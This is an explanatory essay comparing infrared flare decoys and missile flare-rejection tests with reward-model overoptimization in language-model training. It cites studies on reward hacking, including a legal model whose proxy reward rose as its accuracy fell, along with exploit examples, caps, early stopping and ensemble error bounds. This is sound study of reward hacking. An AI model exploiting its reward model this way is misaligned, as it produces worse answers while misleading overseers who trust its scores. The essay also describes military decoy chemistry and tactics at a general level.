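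Aircraft have no room for a decoy that large. A common US Navy flare fits in a tube 5.81 inches long and 1.43 inches wide, so it has to be hotter than the aircraft to make up for its smaller area. The early seekers worked at wavelengths of 1.8 to 2.5 micrometres, according to the *L-166 Review of Expendable Infrared Countermeasures* from MSIAC, NATO's munitions safety centre. The review puts an aircraft's average radiating temperature at about 700 K (427 °C). By Planck's law, which relates a body's temperature to its radiation at each wavelength, an ideal emitter at 2,000 °C gives off nearly 700 times as much per unit of area at 2.2 micrometres as one at 427 °C. A burning pellet can therefore outshine an engine in that band.

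Magnesium and Teflon, bound with a synthetic rubber called Viton, supply that temperature. The magnesium takes fluorine from the Teflon and leaves carbon behind:

$$2\,\mathrm{Mg} + \mathrm{C_2F_4} \rightarrow 2\,\mathrm{MgF_2} + 2\,\mathrm{C}.$$

The reaction heats the carbon particles until they glow, and carbon radiates almost as strongly as any material can at a given temperature. Saunders and colleagues had wanted ship decoys to react with air or water, to save weight. A magnesium-Teflon flare instead carries its own oxidiser, so it needs no air and can heat up quickly in a fast, thin airstream. It needs to heat up quickly because drag slows it sharply after ejection. Proietti points out in a reference article that a flare that brightens too slowly may reach full intensity only when it is too far from the aircraft.

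Designers can make a pellet last longer by slowing its burn, but this lowers its intensity. How quickly the flare separates from the aircraft depends mostly on drag and on how the dispenser ejects it. White reports that altitude and airspeed have little effect on the reaction temperature. Intensity varies more. Toothman and Loughmiller assumed that a stationary flare lost a third of its intensity between 10,000 and 35,000 feet, and that speed reduced it further.

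### The ATOLL study and the problem of timing

Toothman and Loughmiller worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory, which cleared their originally secret study for public release in 2002. They had good data on the missile because it was an accurate copy of the early Sidewinder. Earlier studies had found that manoeuvres alone gave two US Navy fighters, the F-4B and F-8, only partial protection, so Toothman and Loughmiller added a single flare to a computer simulation of the missile's flight and varied when the aircraft ejected it.

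The flare usually worked, either by drawing the missile away or by setting off the missile's infrared fuse so that the warhead exploded behind the aircraft. Setting off the fuse sometimes saved the aircraft even when the missile was only 100 feet away as the flare was ejected.

A flare's success depended on timing. For 39 combinations of aircraft, launch range, angle and manoeuvre, the researchers calculated the interval in which ejecting a flare would decoy the missile. It lasted about 3 seconds for the shortest-range launches and about 9 for the longest. Every interval included the moment of launch, but in two of them a flare ejected a tenth of a second after launch would have failed. Ejecting a flare within two seconds of the missile's motor igniting worked in 87 percent of cases.

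The obvious rules of thumb for ejecting flares failed. In one set of cases, a flare ejected when the missile was 500 feet away seemed certain to set off the warhead early. In others, the pilot had to eject it at 1,100 feet or more, and in one case it worked only at about 250 feet. The simulation also produced what the researchers called holes, stretches of the missile's path where a flare failed even though it would have worked both earlier and later. The F-4B ejected flares from either side, and in level flight a flare from the side away from the missile was only about a third as effective as one from the near side.

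A pilot could not be expected to judge any of this by eye. Toothman and Loughmiller recommended an automatic launch detector connected to the flare dispenser. Crews without a reliable warning can release flares continuously over a dangerous area. White considers this highly effective but notes that it uses a very large number of flares.

The percentages are less reliable than the finding about timing. The simulation used early measurements of a flare that later proved brighter than measured, released only one flare at a time, and assumed that the aircraft wasn't using its afterburner, which would have made the aircraft much brighter. The researchers called their work exploratory. But even a brighter flare would have to be in the right place while the missile could respond to it.

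### Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward model

A reward model also works well only under certain conditions, and an optimizer searching for high scores can push the reward model outside them. Measuring the resulting damage would take a great many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with another model.

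The researchers treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. This "gold" model produced 100,000 labels by comparing pairs of answers. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized a language model against each proxy. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could track both the proxy's score and the supposedly true one during optimization.

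They measured the amount of search by KL divergence, which describes how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. It is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. For best-of-K selection it depends only on the number of candidates:

$$D = \ln K - \frac{K-1}{K}.$$

A choice among four candidates gives $D = 0.64$, and a choice among 1,000 gives 5.9. With $d = \sqrt{D}$, two curves fitted the gold score, measured as a gain over the original model:

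$$R_{\text{best-of-}K} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. At first the gain comes mainly from the $\alpha$ term. As $d$ grows, the $\beta$ term makes the gold score fall, while the proxy's score keeps rising.

The best-of-K curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain is largest at about 150 candidates and falls to zero at about 24 million. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. A larger proxy reward model lowers $\beta$, which allows more search before the decline.

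Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-K formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random error alone would not explain the fall. If a proxy's score equals the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, the expected true score still rises with the proxy's score. It simply rises more slowly, by a factor of

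$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true score})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true score}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

A decline requires some other kind of error. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. In the training data, for example, longer answers may nearly always be better, so the model learns to reward length. Optimization then produces answers far longer than any in the data, and the extra length no longer improves them.

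These experiments are dated, since they used GPT-3 models. The gold model was a stand-in for human preferences, and the curves don't measure where it gets those preferences wrong. The researchers also warned that the curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the evaluator.

### What newer models have added

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how much search a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, true quality varies between answers with standard deviation $\sigma$, a fraction $p$ of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt, and people or models have made $M$ comparisons. The gain in true quality then cannot exceed

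$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Beyond a certain limit, more search cannot help because the data contain no more information about which answers are best. More data raises that limit very slowly. As the number of comparisons, $M$, increased from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gain rose roughly with the square root of $\ln M$. That 500-fold increase in data only about doubles $\ln M$, from 6.4 to 12.6.

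This limit is not very strict for best-of-K selection, because $D$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Reinforcement learning reaches the limit faster. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. If both results hold, 500 times as much data would support only about 40 percent more steps. Aouad and colleagues did not test this directly, because they imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers instead of training a model against the proxy.

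True quality does not always rise before it falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward climbed during reinforcement learning while its accuracy on 320 unseen questions fell by 43 percentage points. It went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. During the 476-step run, accuracy on a separate measure of 84 questions was 50 percent at step 15, 44 percent at step 30 and 33 percent at step 45. Any early improvement was over before step 15.

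Not every flawed proxy causes a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every output by the same amount. It still ranks them correctly, so best-of-K selection picks the best one. The same paper cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues, who found that under different conditions true quality could also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the outputs that the search is likely to find.

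The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, direct preference optimization, which trains a model directly on preference pairs, deteriorates in a similar way when training moves the model far from its starting point. Prompts can be overoptimized too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case from Wahi (2026) in which a measure of how well a model's explanations matched the desired ones rose from 23 to 80 percent after a prompt change. The model had copied the wording and was no more precise at finding defects.

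### How far the flare comparison holds

Flares and overlong answers exploit the same kind of weakness. Brightness was a good way to tell an aircraft from sky and cloud, and length may be a good guide to quality among ordinary answers. Neither is reliable once aircrews release flares or optimization produces answers that are longer without being better.

A decoy needs a larger advantage against a spin-scan seeker than against best-of-K selection. The seeker averages its sources, so a flare only slightly brighter than the aircraft pulls the aim point just past the midpoint between them. Best-of-K selection returns the top-scoring output, however small its lead.

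*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a small example. A model gives a good answer 49 percent of the time, a mediocre one 49 percent of the time, and an exploit 2 percent of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. A single random answer has an average true value of 0.74. Choosing the best of four raises this to 0.84, because the four usually include a good answer and no exploit. With 100 candidates, the exploit appears 87 percent of the time. It is chosen whenever it appears, even though it scores only 0.02 higher than a good answer, so the average true value falls to 0.47.

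Reinforcement learning lies between averaging and picking a single winner. Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward, with a strength $\lambda$. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use the known solution to this problem, in which the ideal trained model gives an output $y$ the probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\tilde r(y)/\lambda},$$

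where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\tilde r$ is the proxy's score. Overrating an output by $\delta$ therefore multiplies its weight by $e^{\delta/\lambda}$. In the seeker's average, doubling a flare's intensity doubles its weight. Here, doubling the overrating squares the multiplier. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the loss from a flawed reward grows exponentially both with the size of the error and as the penalty weakens.

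The two cases differ more sharply in timing. The ATOLL missile could follow a flare only if the flare burned in the right place during the right few seconds, and the crew had to release the flare without seeing what the seeker was doing. A fixed reward model always gives the same exploit the same score, so training can find and reinforce it at any time. The flare had to stay in the seeker's view, and the nearest equivalent for an exploit is that the model being trained must occasionally produce it, or something close enough to lead to it, before training starts.

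### Capping or doubting extreme scores

A flare works by being brighter than any engine, but a seeker cannot reject flares with a fixed brightness limit because it measures irradiance but not range. An aircraft at 500 metres delivers 100 times the irradiance of the same aircraft at 5 km, so a limit low enough to exclude a distant flare would also exclude a nearby aircraft. Sudden brightening is not a reliable sign of a flare either, because an aircraft also brightens suddenly when it lights its afterburner. Later designers looked for other signs, such as the flare's colour.

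A limit suits reward models better than heat seekers, because a reward score doesn't depend on distance. Developers can replace every score above some cap $c$ with $c$. Suppose, in the formula for reinforcement learning, that good answers score 2, an exploit a million times rarer scores 6, and $\lambda = 0.25$. The exploit's extra weight is $e^{16}$, or about 9 million, so it ends up about nine times as common as the good answers. With a cap of 3, its extra weight is only $e^4$, or about 55, and it remains rarer than one answer in 10,000. Even a loosely chosen cap helps when the exploit scores far above any honest answer.

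The cap fails when the exploit's score looks normal. In the three-answer example, a cap of 0.63 changes nothing, because the exploit still beats the good answer's 0.62. A cap of 0.62 makes them tie. If the developer then picks at random among the tied candidates, the average true value with 100 candidates rises from 0.47 to 0.88, because good answers are much more common than exploits. But a cap of 0.48 makes all three answers tie and lowers the average to 0.74, the same as with no selection. To find the useful range, the developer would already have to know what scores honest answers earn.

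Even when a cap blocks every exploit, it stops the reward model from distinguishing very good answers from excellent ones. This problem grows as the model being trained improves. If the cap is set just above the scores of the original model's best answers, many of the trained model's answers will eventually reach it, and the reward will then do little to improve the model further.

The empirical evidence for caps is much weaker than the arithmetic argument for them. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. measured the effect of limiting the search, but neither group tested a limit on scores. Attributing the decline to unfamiliar answers makes caps plausible, but an answer can be unfamiliar without having an extreme score. Between steps 15 and 45, the legal model's average proxy reward rose only from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy fell by 17 points. Averages can hide a few extreme cases, but nothing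 in these figures suggests that the model had to reach exceptional scores before its accuracy fell.

Developers can also inspect answers with extreme scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, advises monitoring such examples during training. This keeps the distinction between good and excellent answers, and a reviewer who finds an exploit learns what the reward model gets wrong. But the review takes time. If training produces a million answers, someone has to read 1,000 of them to cover the top 0.1 percent. The book doesn't measure how many exploits such a review would catch. In the three-answer example, the exploit would be in the top 2 percent of the original model's output, so the top 0.1 percent would consist entirely of exploits, but a real model's highest-scoring answers would also include its best honest work.

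Stopping early has more evidence behind it. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had about the same effect as ending training sooner and gave no better true score at the same KL divergence, although they cautioned that this could depend on their settings. Stopping when the true score peaks avoids the later decline, but developers can't locate the peak from the proxy's score, which keeps rising. They need a separate measure of quality that the optimizer is not using. Gao and colleagues used their gold model for this. Outside an experiment, it usually means paying people to judge more answers.

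## Two-band and time-based flare rejection, and the flares built to pass it

A magnesium-Teflon flare outshines an engine because it is hotter, and hotter bodies emit a larger share of their radiation at short wavelengths. A seeker that measures two infrared bands can compare them and recognise the flare, however bright it is.

### Comparing two infrared bands

Planck's law gives the size of the difference. For an ideal emitter at temperature $T$, the radiation from each unit of area at wavelength $\lambda$ follows

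$$L(\lambda,T)\propto\frac{1}{\lambda^{5}\left(e^{c/\lambda T}-1\right)},$$

where $c$ is about 14,388 micrometre-kelvins. At 2,200 K, roughly the temperature of a flare, the value at 2.5 micrometres is about 4.9 times the value at 4.5 micrometres. At 900 K, a plausible figure for hot engine parts, it is only about 1.1 times. The emitter's area multiplies both values, so it cancels when the seeker divides one by the other. Range cancels too, except that air absorbs some wavelengths more than others. A pellet twice the size doubles both signals and leaves the ratio at 4.9.

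Measured flares and aircraft differ even more. MSIAC puts the ratio of the long band (3.5–4.8 micrometres) to the short band (1.8–2.5 micrometres) at 7 to 10 for aircraft and about 0.3 for magnesium-Teflon flares. Planck's law accounts for most of that gap. Ideal emitters at 700 K and 2,000 K, the average temperatures MSIAC quotes for aircraft and flares, would give ratios of nearly 7 and about 0.4.

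The seeker divides the long-band signal by the short-band signal to test a physical relation that neither channel can measure alone. Suppose an aircraft delivers 8 units of radiation in the long band and 1 in the short band, while a flare delivers 30 and 100. The ratio is 8 for the aircraft and 0.3 for the flare. If the seeker instead picked the brighter object in each channel, it would pick the flare both times. Averaging the channels or giving each a veto, as developers do with ensembles of AI evaluators, would not change that outcome.

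White describes two ways to build a two-band seeker. It can have two detectors with different filters, or one detector behind a reticle whose segments pass different bands. Oh, Doo and colleagues (2000), in *New counter-countermeasure algorithm for two-color infrared seekers*, proposed an algorithm for when the flare's and aircraft's signals are mixed. It calculates the ratio of the incoming signals, builds a histogram of the results, finds the flare's ratio in it and then extracts the aircraft's signal.

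The separation matters because a flare starts out beside the aircraft. In the example above, their combined signal is 38 units in the long band and 101 in the short band, a ratio of about 0.4. A seeker that cannot yet separate the two will classify the whole patch as a flare and discard the aircraft with it.

### Ultraviolet and the rosette scan

Later versions of the Stinger, an American shoulder-fired missile, detect both infrared and ultraviolet. According to James (2016) in *Modelling Ultraviolet Threats*, the Chinese FN-16 and the Russian Verba also have ultraviolet detectors. James explains that in daylight the air scatters ultraviolet from the sun, so the sky looks evenly bright in ultraviolet with or without clouds. An aircraft blocks that light and appears as a dark patch, while a flare appears as a bright spot.

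James expects designers to use wavelengths of 280 to 400 nanometres. At shorter ultraviolet wavelengths, the atmosphere absorbs the sunlight, leaving only very hot objects such as flares and rocket plumes visible. A seeker working there could detect a flare but not the aircraft it should track. The dark patch disappears at night, and the range at which a seeker can detect it depends on the aircraft's size and how much ultraviolet its paint reflects.

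These Stingers also replaced the reticle with a rosette scan. Two optical elements turn in opposite directions at different speeds, sweeping a very small field of view through loops arranged like the petals of a flower. Because the direction of view is known at each instant, the seeker can assemble a rough picture with a single detector. *Modelling Fast Jet Infrared Countermeasures*, by Glover, Richardson and Barlow, models such a seeker with a field of view 0.2 degrees wide that scans an area of 5 degrees.

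All the petals cross at the centre, so the seeker samples the object it is tracking more often than anything near the edge. A flare that separates quickly soon leaves the seeker's small view. But a designer cannot shrink that view indefinitely, because a very small view leaves gaps between the petals where the seeker sees nothing (Jahng, Hong and colleagues, 1999, *Dynamic simulation of the rosette scanning infrared seeker and an infrared counter-countermeasure*).

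A seeker can use two bands without comparing them. The US patent *Dual spectral range target tracking seeker* covers a rosette-scanning infrared and ultraviolet seeker whose electronics continuously switch to whichever mode is more useful. Switching helps when one signal is weak, but it does not by itself check whether the two signals fit the same object.

### A trigger and a response

A flare must brighten quickly, which can reveal that it is a decoy, although an afterburner can also cause a sudden rise in brightness. White says that a missile can use such timing features to trigger other checks, but that they are not enough on their own to identify a decoy.

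The flare's motion can also act as a trigger. A seeker that starts to follow a flare as it falls behind has to turn at a different rate. Jackman (2011), in *Pre-emptive Infrared Countermeasures*, describes two responses that a trigger can start:

- With track memory, the seeker stops tracking for a set time and keeps turning at the rate it had before the trigger. It coasts towards where the aircraft should be.
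- With track-angle bias, the seeker stops tracking and swings forward by a set angle. When it resumes, the aircraft should be in view and the flare behind it should not.

A scanning seeker can also narrow its view for a moment and ignore anything outside a small area around the aircraft's predicted position.

These responses suit an unreliable trigger because a false alarm does little harm. If a pilot lights the afterburner and the seeker responds by coasting for half a second, it will usually find the aircraft again. A test that runs all the time does more harm. In Jackman's simulations, adding a permanent two-band test to one seeker raised the share of aircraft that escaped without releasing any flares from 11 to 20 percent.

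A forward swing works only when the missile sees the aircraft partly from the side. If a flare has fallen 50 metres behind an aircraft that is 1,500 metres from the missile, the gap spans 1.9 degrees when seen from the side. From directly behind, it spans almost nothing, so swinging forward cannot separate the aircraft from the flare. The best setting Jackman found was 1 degree for half a second for a fast jet, and 0.6 degrees for a slower transport aircraft. Even for a single aircraft the setting was a compromise, because a swing large enough for some approach angles pushed the seeker past the aircraft at others.

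### Flares that pass the tests

To pass the two-band test, a flare must emit more in the long band and less in the short one. Chemists can do this without cooling the flame to engine temperature, because hot gases radiate at particular wavelengths instead of following Planck's curve. MSIAC explains that the ingredients should produce plenty of carbon dioxide or certain boron compounds, which emit in the long band. They should produce little water or hydrogen fluoride, which emit in the short band, and no soot, which would glow like an ordinary flare.

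Elbit Systems' *Advanced spectral flares against heat-seeking missiles* lists spectral flares in the same sizes as two common ordinary flares, so an aircraft can carry just as many. Elbit, the manufacturer, calls them combat-proven. The main drawback MSIAC identifies is safety. Spectral mixtures contain at least enough oxygen to burn completely, which makes them very sensitive. Some contain explosives such as nitroglycerine or TNT, and some can sustain a detonation. Ordinary flare material is insensitive to friction, though a bullet can ignite it.

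Another approach is to make the decoy cooler by using a pyrophoric material, which ignites on contact with air and burns at a lower temperature than magnesium and Teflon. The U.S. Army helicopter maintenance manual *TM 55-1520-240-23-10* describes the XM211, a cartridge 8 inches long and 1 inch square that holds a stack of pyrophoric foil pieces.

The main weakness of a cool decoy is that it emits little for its size. At 4.5 micrometres, an ideal emitter at 900 K gives off about a tenth as much per unit of area as one at 2,200 K, so it needs about ten times the area to be equally bright in that band. Foil helps to make up for this because a cloud of it has a large area for its weight. Even so, White notes that pyrophoric decoys are usually dimmer than ordinary flares, which suits them to aircraft that emit less. Altitude and airspeed also affect them, because they depend on oxygen from the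 air.

A flare can pass the ultraviolet test by emitting no ultraviolet. Glover and colleagues cite earlier work on transport aircraft which found that the flare's smoke must not emit any either. Emitting none is enough against a seeker that rejects bright spots, but not against one that requires a dark patch, because a small pellet blocks very little of the sky.

A flare that brightens slowly will not set off a rise-time trigger. But it loses the benefit of a fast start, so White expects it to work mainly at longer range and does not consider it dependable by itself. Proietti describes the rise time as a trade-off, since some missiles can detect a flare that brightens too quickly.

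To help flares pass motion tests, manufacturers gave them fins and a streamlined nose to reduce drag, and then added small rocket motors. A propelled flare stays in view even when the seeker swings forward. Airforce Technology quotes a specialist named Armitage as saying that a flare flying ahead of the aircraft "behaves more like an aircraft than the aircraft itself." The motor and fins add weight and take up space that could hold burning material.

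### Mixed salvos

Each of these decoys is designed to pass a particular kind of test, and a crew under attack does not know which one the missile uses. In 2012, White knew of no system in service that could recognise the type of heat-seeking missile. Crews therefore release different decoys together and in sequence. White adds that the geometry changes as the missile closes in, so a combination that fails at 10,000 feet may save the aircraft at 2,000 feet.

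The US Army planned its newer decoys with this in mind. According to FAS's *Advanced Infrared Countermeasure Munition (AIRCMM)*, the XM211 and XM212 were to supplement the M206 flare. The US Army manual warns that neither is a substitute for the M206, and a single dispenser system can hold all three. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, describes flight tests in which testers combined different flares in one sequence and then adjusted the timing and pattern.

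Salvos use up decoys quickly. A typical Navy dispenser system has at least two blocks of 30 cartridges, so an aircraft with 60 flares can release 60 singles or ten salvos of six. Crews who release flares continuously run out even faster. Jackman calculates that a transport aircraft with 300 flares could release two every two seconds for five minutes. At six per release, the flares would last 100 seconds.

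### Simulated attacks on a fast jet

Public figures for these contests come mostly from simulations. Jackman modelled attacks on a jet flying at 200 m/s at an altitude of 1 km, from 10 ranges and 24 directions, or 240 attacks for each condition. The jet released two ordinary flares half a second after the missile came within 1,500 metres. Any missile that stayed at least 2 metres away counted as a miss.

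The missiles had either a spin-scan seeker or a conical-scan seeker, a later type whose field of view circles the target. Without flares, the jet escaped 19 percent of attacks by spin-scan missiles and 11 percent by conical-scan missiles. The table gives its escape rate with flares.

| Flare rejection in the seeker | Spin-scan | Conical-scan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Forward swing, triggered by turning rate | 88% | 71% |
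| Forward swing, triggered by rise time | 53% | 47% |
| Two-band test | 38% | 34% |

The two middle rows differ only in what triggers the forward swing. The sudden rise in brightness stood out more clearly than the change in turning rate, so using it as the trigger rejected many more flares. The two-band test worked better still and made the flares nearly useless. Against the conical-scan seeker with that test, two flares raised the jet's chance of escape only from 20 to 34 percent.

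Jackman also varied the release time for missiles fired from 2, 3 and 4 km, and earlier release helped a great deal. Against the conical-scan seeker with a rise-time trigger, two ordinary flares always worked if the jet released them between half a second before launch and one second after. That result depended on the trigger becoming active only after launch. When Jackman switched the trigger on earlier, in a separate set of attacks at 1 km altitude, release near launch saved the jet in 63 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the exact moment. Flares released near launch also worked against the two-band seekers from most directions, but a large transport aircraft had no reliable release time against the conical-scan version.

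Glover and colleagues studied attacks on an F/A-18 fighter by a rosette-scanning missile that rejected any infrared source that also emitted ultraviolet. Each trial had 924 attacks, which varied in altitude, direction and range.

| What the aircraft did | Escaped |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.0% |
| Released one ordinary flare | 50.0% |
| Released one spectral flare | 72.1% |
| Released five ordinary flares, 0.3 seconds apart | 97.2% |
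| Released one spectral flare and climbed at 60 degrees | 97.4% |
| Released two spectral flares, one igniting 3 seconds late, and climbed at 60 degrees | 98.9% |

The spectral flare emitted no ultraviolet, so the seeker could not reject it. It still failed in more than a quarter of the attacks, mostly because it burned out before the aircraft left the seeker's view. The climb solved much of that problem by moving the aircraft away from the flare more quickly.

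More surprisingly, ordinary flares could protect the aircraft even though the seeker rejected them as designed. While a flare was close to the aircraft, the two formed a single source that emitted both infrared and ultraviolet, so the seeker rejected the aircraft too, an effect the researchers call masking. One flare masks the aircraft only briefly, but a quick series of five masks it long enough for it to escape. Earlier studies had judged ordinary flares inadequate against ultraviolet seekers. Glover and colleagues say that their model overstated masking, but also that a better model of the flare's tail and smoke might show a stronger effect, so its true size is uncertain.

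More flares did not always help. When the aircraft released two spectral flares a second apart and flew straight on, it escaped 84.6 percent of the time. The second flare appeared close to the aircraft and pulled the seeker's view back towards it. When the aircraft released both flares together and one ignited three seconds late, it escaped 98.2 percent of the time. The late ignition removed that pull, but this pair also burned for two seconds longer in total, which would have helped anyway.

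### What an escape rate leaves out

The 97 percent escape rate is the share of cases on the researchers' grid in which the aircraft escaped. It would equal a pilot's chance of survival only if real attacks were spread evenly over the same ranges and directions. The grid includes shots that could not have hit, which is why the F/A-18 escaped in 30 percent of cases without doing anything. A trained operator would avoid many of those shots.

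The miss
iles in both studies are also guesses, assembled from public sources, and neither study modelled a specific weapon in service. Jackman doubts that a real two-band seeker would work like the conical-scan version in the simulation, which limited and combined the two signals instead of calculating their ratio. Such details can greatly affect the results. When a missile with that seeker came from directly behind, a flare with a quarter of the normal intensity protected the jet better than a standard flare, probably because Jackman had designed the test around the standard one.

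Neither study combined colour and motion tests in one seeker. Glover and colleagues acknowledge that their climb relies on a missile with no motion test, so their highest figures apply to a missile with only some of the defences described above. They also left out weather and noise, and sent only one missile at a time. Jackman likewise omitted noise and atmospheric absorption from the runs that varied release time.

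Software errors can produce high escape rates. In one trial, Glover and colleagues delayed the flare by cutting the range of the aircraft's missile-warning system from 6 km to 3 km, and the escape rate with a single flare was 97.0 percent. They discarded the result because the program had not modelled the blind zone that a less sensitive warning system would have. The result was almost identical to the valid ones, so nobody could have detected the error from the escape rate alone.

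The researchers also chose their tactics by looking at the results. They tried a climb at 45 degrees, which gave 91.7 percent, then 30 degrees, which did worse, and then 60 degrees with a longer climb. The final figure comes from the same grid of attacks that guided these choices, so it may somewhat overstate how well the tactics work. A decoy designer with a simulator gets a score for every attempt, as an AI model does in training, but the score comes from a model of the seeker, not from the enemy's missile.

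Chemring, which makes flares and so has a commercial interest in the results, funded Jackman's research, supplied the simulation software for both studies and employed one of the three people who wrote the F/A-18 study. Jackman found standard flares weak against newer seekers, so the results do not look like advertising. But independent checks would be stronger evidence, and both studies call for comparison with live trials.

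White explains that if a seeker with flare rejection follows a decoy, a useful trial has to record whether the rejection was triggered and whether the seeker moved on to another decoy in the sequence. If the seeker stays with the aircraft, the trial has to record whether it was ever drawn away. An escape rate alone doesn't show whether a flare passed the rejection test or never triggered it.

### Which tests held up

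Rise time was the easiest test to pass, because a chemist can make a flare brighten more slowly. The test remained useful as a trigger because it only had to start a brief and fairly harmless response. A flare that brightens slowly enough to avoid the trigger is also somewhat less effective at short range.

The two-band test made a single ordinary flare unreliable, but decoy designers beat it. They needed to match only one ratio, and a chemical mixture in a cartridge of the same size can do that without resembling an engine in any other way. The drawback was more dangerous material or, with pyrophoric foil, less brightness. Buyers still choose pyrophoric decoys, and *Army awards major multi-service aviation countermeasures contract to Chemring* (Chamers, 2026) reports a contract for them worth over $300 million.

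Motion tests made flares even harder to build, since a flare that keeps up with an aircraft needs a motor. But they fail when the missile approaches from directly ahead or behind, which makes them the least complete of these tests. The dark patch an aircraft makes against the ultraviolet sky is probably the hardest feature to fake, because a decoy would have to block about as much of the sky as the aircraft does. Seekers can use this feature only by day, and no public source shows how heavily any missile relies on it.

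Masking gets around the colour and ultraviolet tests without passing either, by using more flares rather than new chemistry. In the F/A-18 simulation, five ordinary flares did as well as one spectral flare with a steep climb, but an aircraft carrying 60 flares could do this only 12 times.

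## Ensembles of reward models: which errors averaging removes

Two-band seekers could reject ordinary flares because the second band added information the first lacked. AI developers also add measurements, most often by training several reward models and averaging their scores. Averaging helps less the more often those models make the same mistakes.

### How many evaluators an ensemble is worth

Suppose $J$ evaluators score the same answer. Evaluator $j$ gives it $q + e_j$, where $q$ is the answer's true quality and $e_j$ is the evaluator's error. Across answers, each evaluator's error averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$. Any two evaluators' errors have correlation $\rho$, so their covariance is $\rho\sigma^2$.

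The ensemble's error, $\bar e$, is the average of the individual errors. Its variance is the sum of $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, divided by $J^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{J\sigma^2+J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2}=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}.$$

If the errors were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2/J$. A correlated ensemble is therefore worth only

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

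independent evaluators. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for groups of people who tend to give similar answers.

With $\rho = 0.6$, five evaluators are equivalent to $5/3.4$, or about 1.5, independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to $100/60.4$, or about 1.66. Adding more evaluators can't raise this effective number above $1/\rho$, which is about 1.67 here.

The limit is easier to see if we split each evaluator's error into a shared part $c$ and a private part $u_j$. Averaging divides the variance of the private part by $J$ and does not change the shared part. If $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.6$, the shared part has a variance of 0.6 and the private part 0.4. Averaging five evaluators reduces the private variance to 0.08, for a total of 0.68. Adding 95 more can remove at most the remaining 0.08. The standard deviation of the error falls from 1 with one evaluator to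 0.82 with five and 0.78 with a hundred.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a similar result for reinforcement learning. As an ensemble of $J$ members grows, a model trained on its average score approaches the model that training on the members' expected score would produce, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{J}$. A large enough ensemble therefore removes errors about flattery that average zero across members, but if the members overrate flattery by two points on average, training on a large ensemble reliably rewards it with two extra points.

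The theorem guarantees little for small ensembles, because the gap also contains a constant that depends on the KL penalty. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty has strength 0.25, that constant could be as large as about 12,000.

### What search does to the remaining error

Best-of-K selection picks the answer with the highest score, and a high score is partly a sign of a large positive error. Afrin and Shihab calculate how bad this can get. If the ensemble's errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$, the selected answer's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

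$$\sqrt{2v\log K},$$

where the logarithm is natural. This leaves out any error that is the same for every answer to a prompt, since it cannot affect the choice.

The proof is short. Write $z_k$ for the ensemble's error on candidate $k$. The assumption about tails means that $e^{\lambda z_k}$ has an expected value of at most $e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$ for any positive $\lambda$. The largest of $K$ positive numbers cannot exceed their sum, so $e^{\lambda \max z_k}$ has an expected value of at most $K e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

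$$\mathbb{E}[\max_k z_k]\le\frac{\log K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2\log K/v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. The selected answer's error is at most the largest error, so the same bound applies to it. The candidates do not need to be independent.

The table gives the limit for normally distributed errors with $\sigma = 1$.

| Ensemble | $v$ | $K = 16$ | $K = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
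|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 1.00 | 2.35 | 5.26 |
| Five, $\rho = 0.6$ | 0.68 | 1.94 | 4.33 |
| A hundred, $\rho = 0.6$ | 0.60 | 1.83 | 4.09 |
| Five, independent | 0.20 | 1.05 | 2.35 |

Searching through 62,500 times as many candidates multiplies the limit by only 2.2. Averaging five independent evaluators offsets that increase, so the limit for five evaluators and a million candidates is the same as for one evaluator and 16 candidates.

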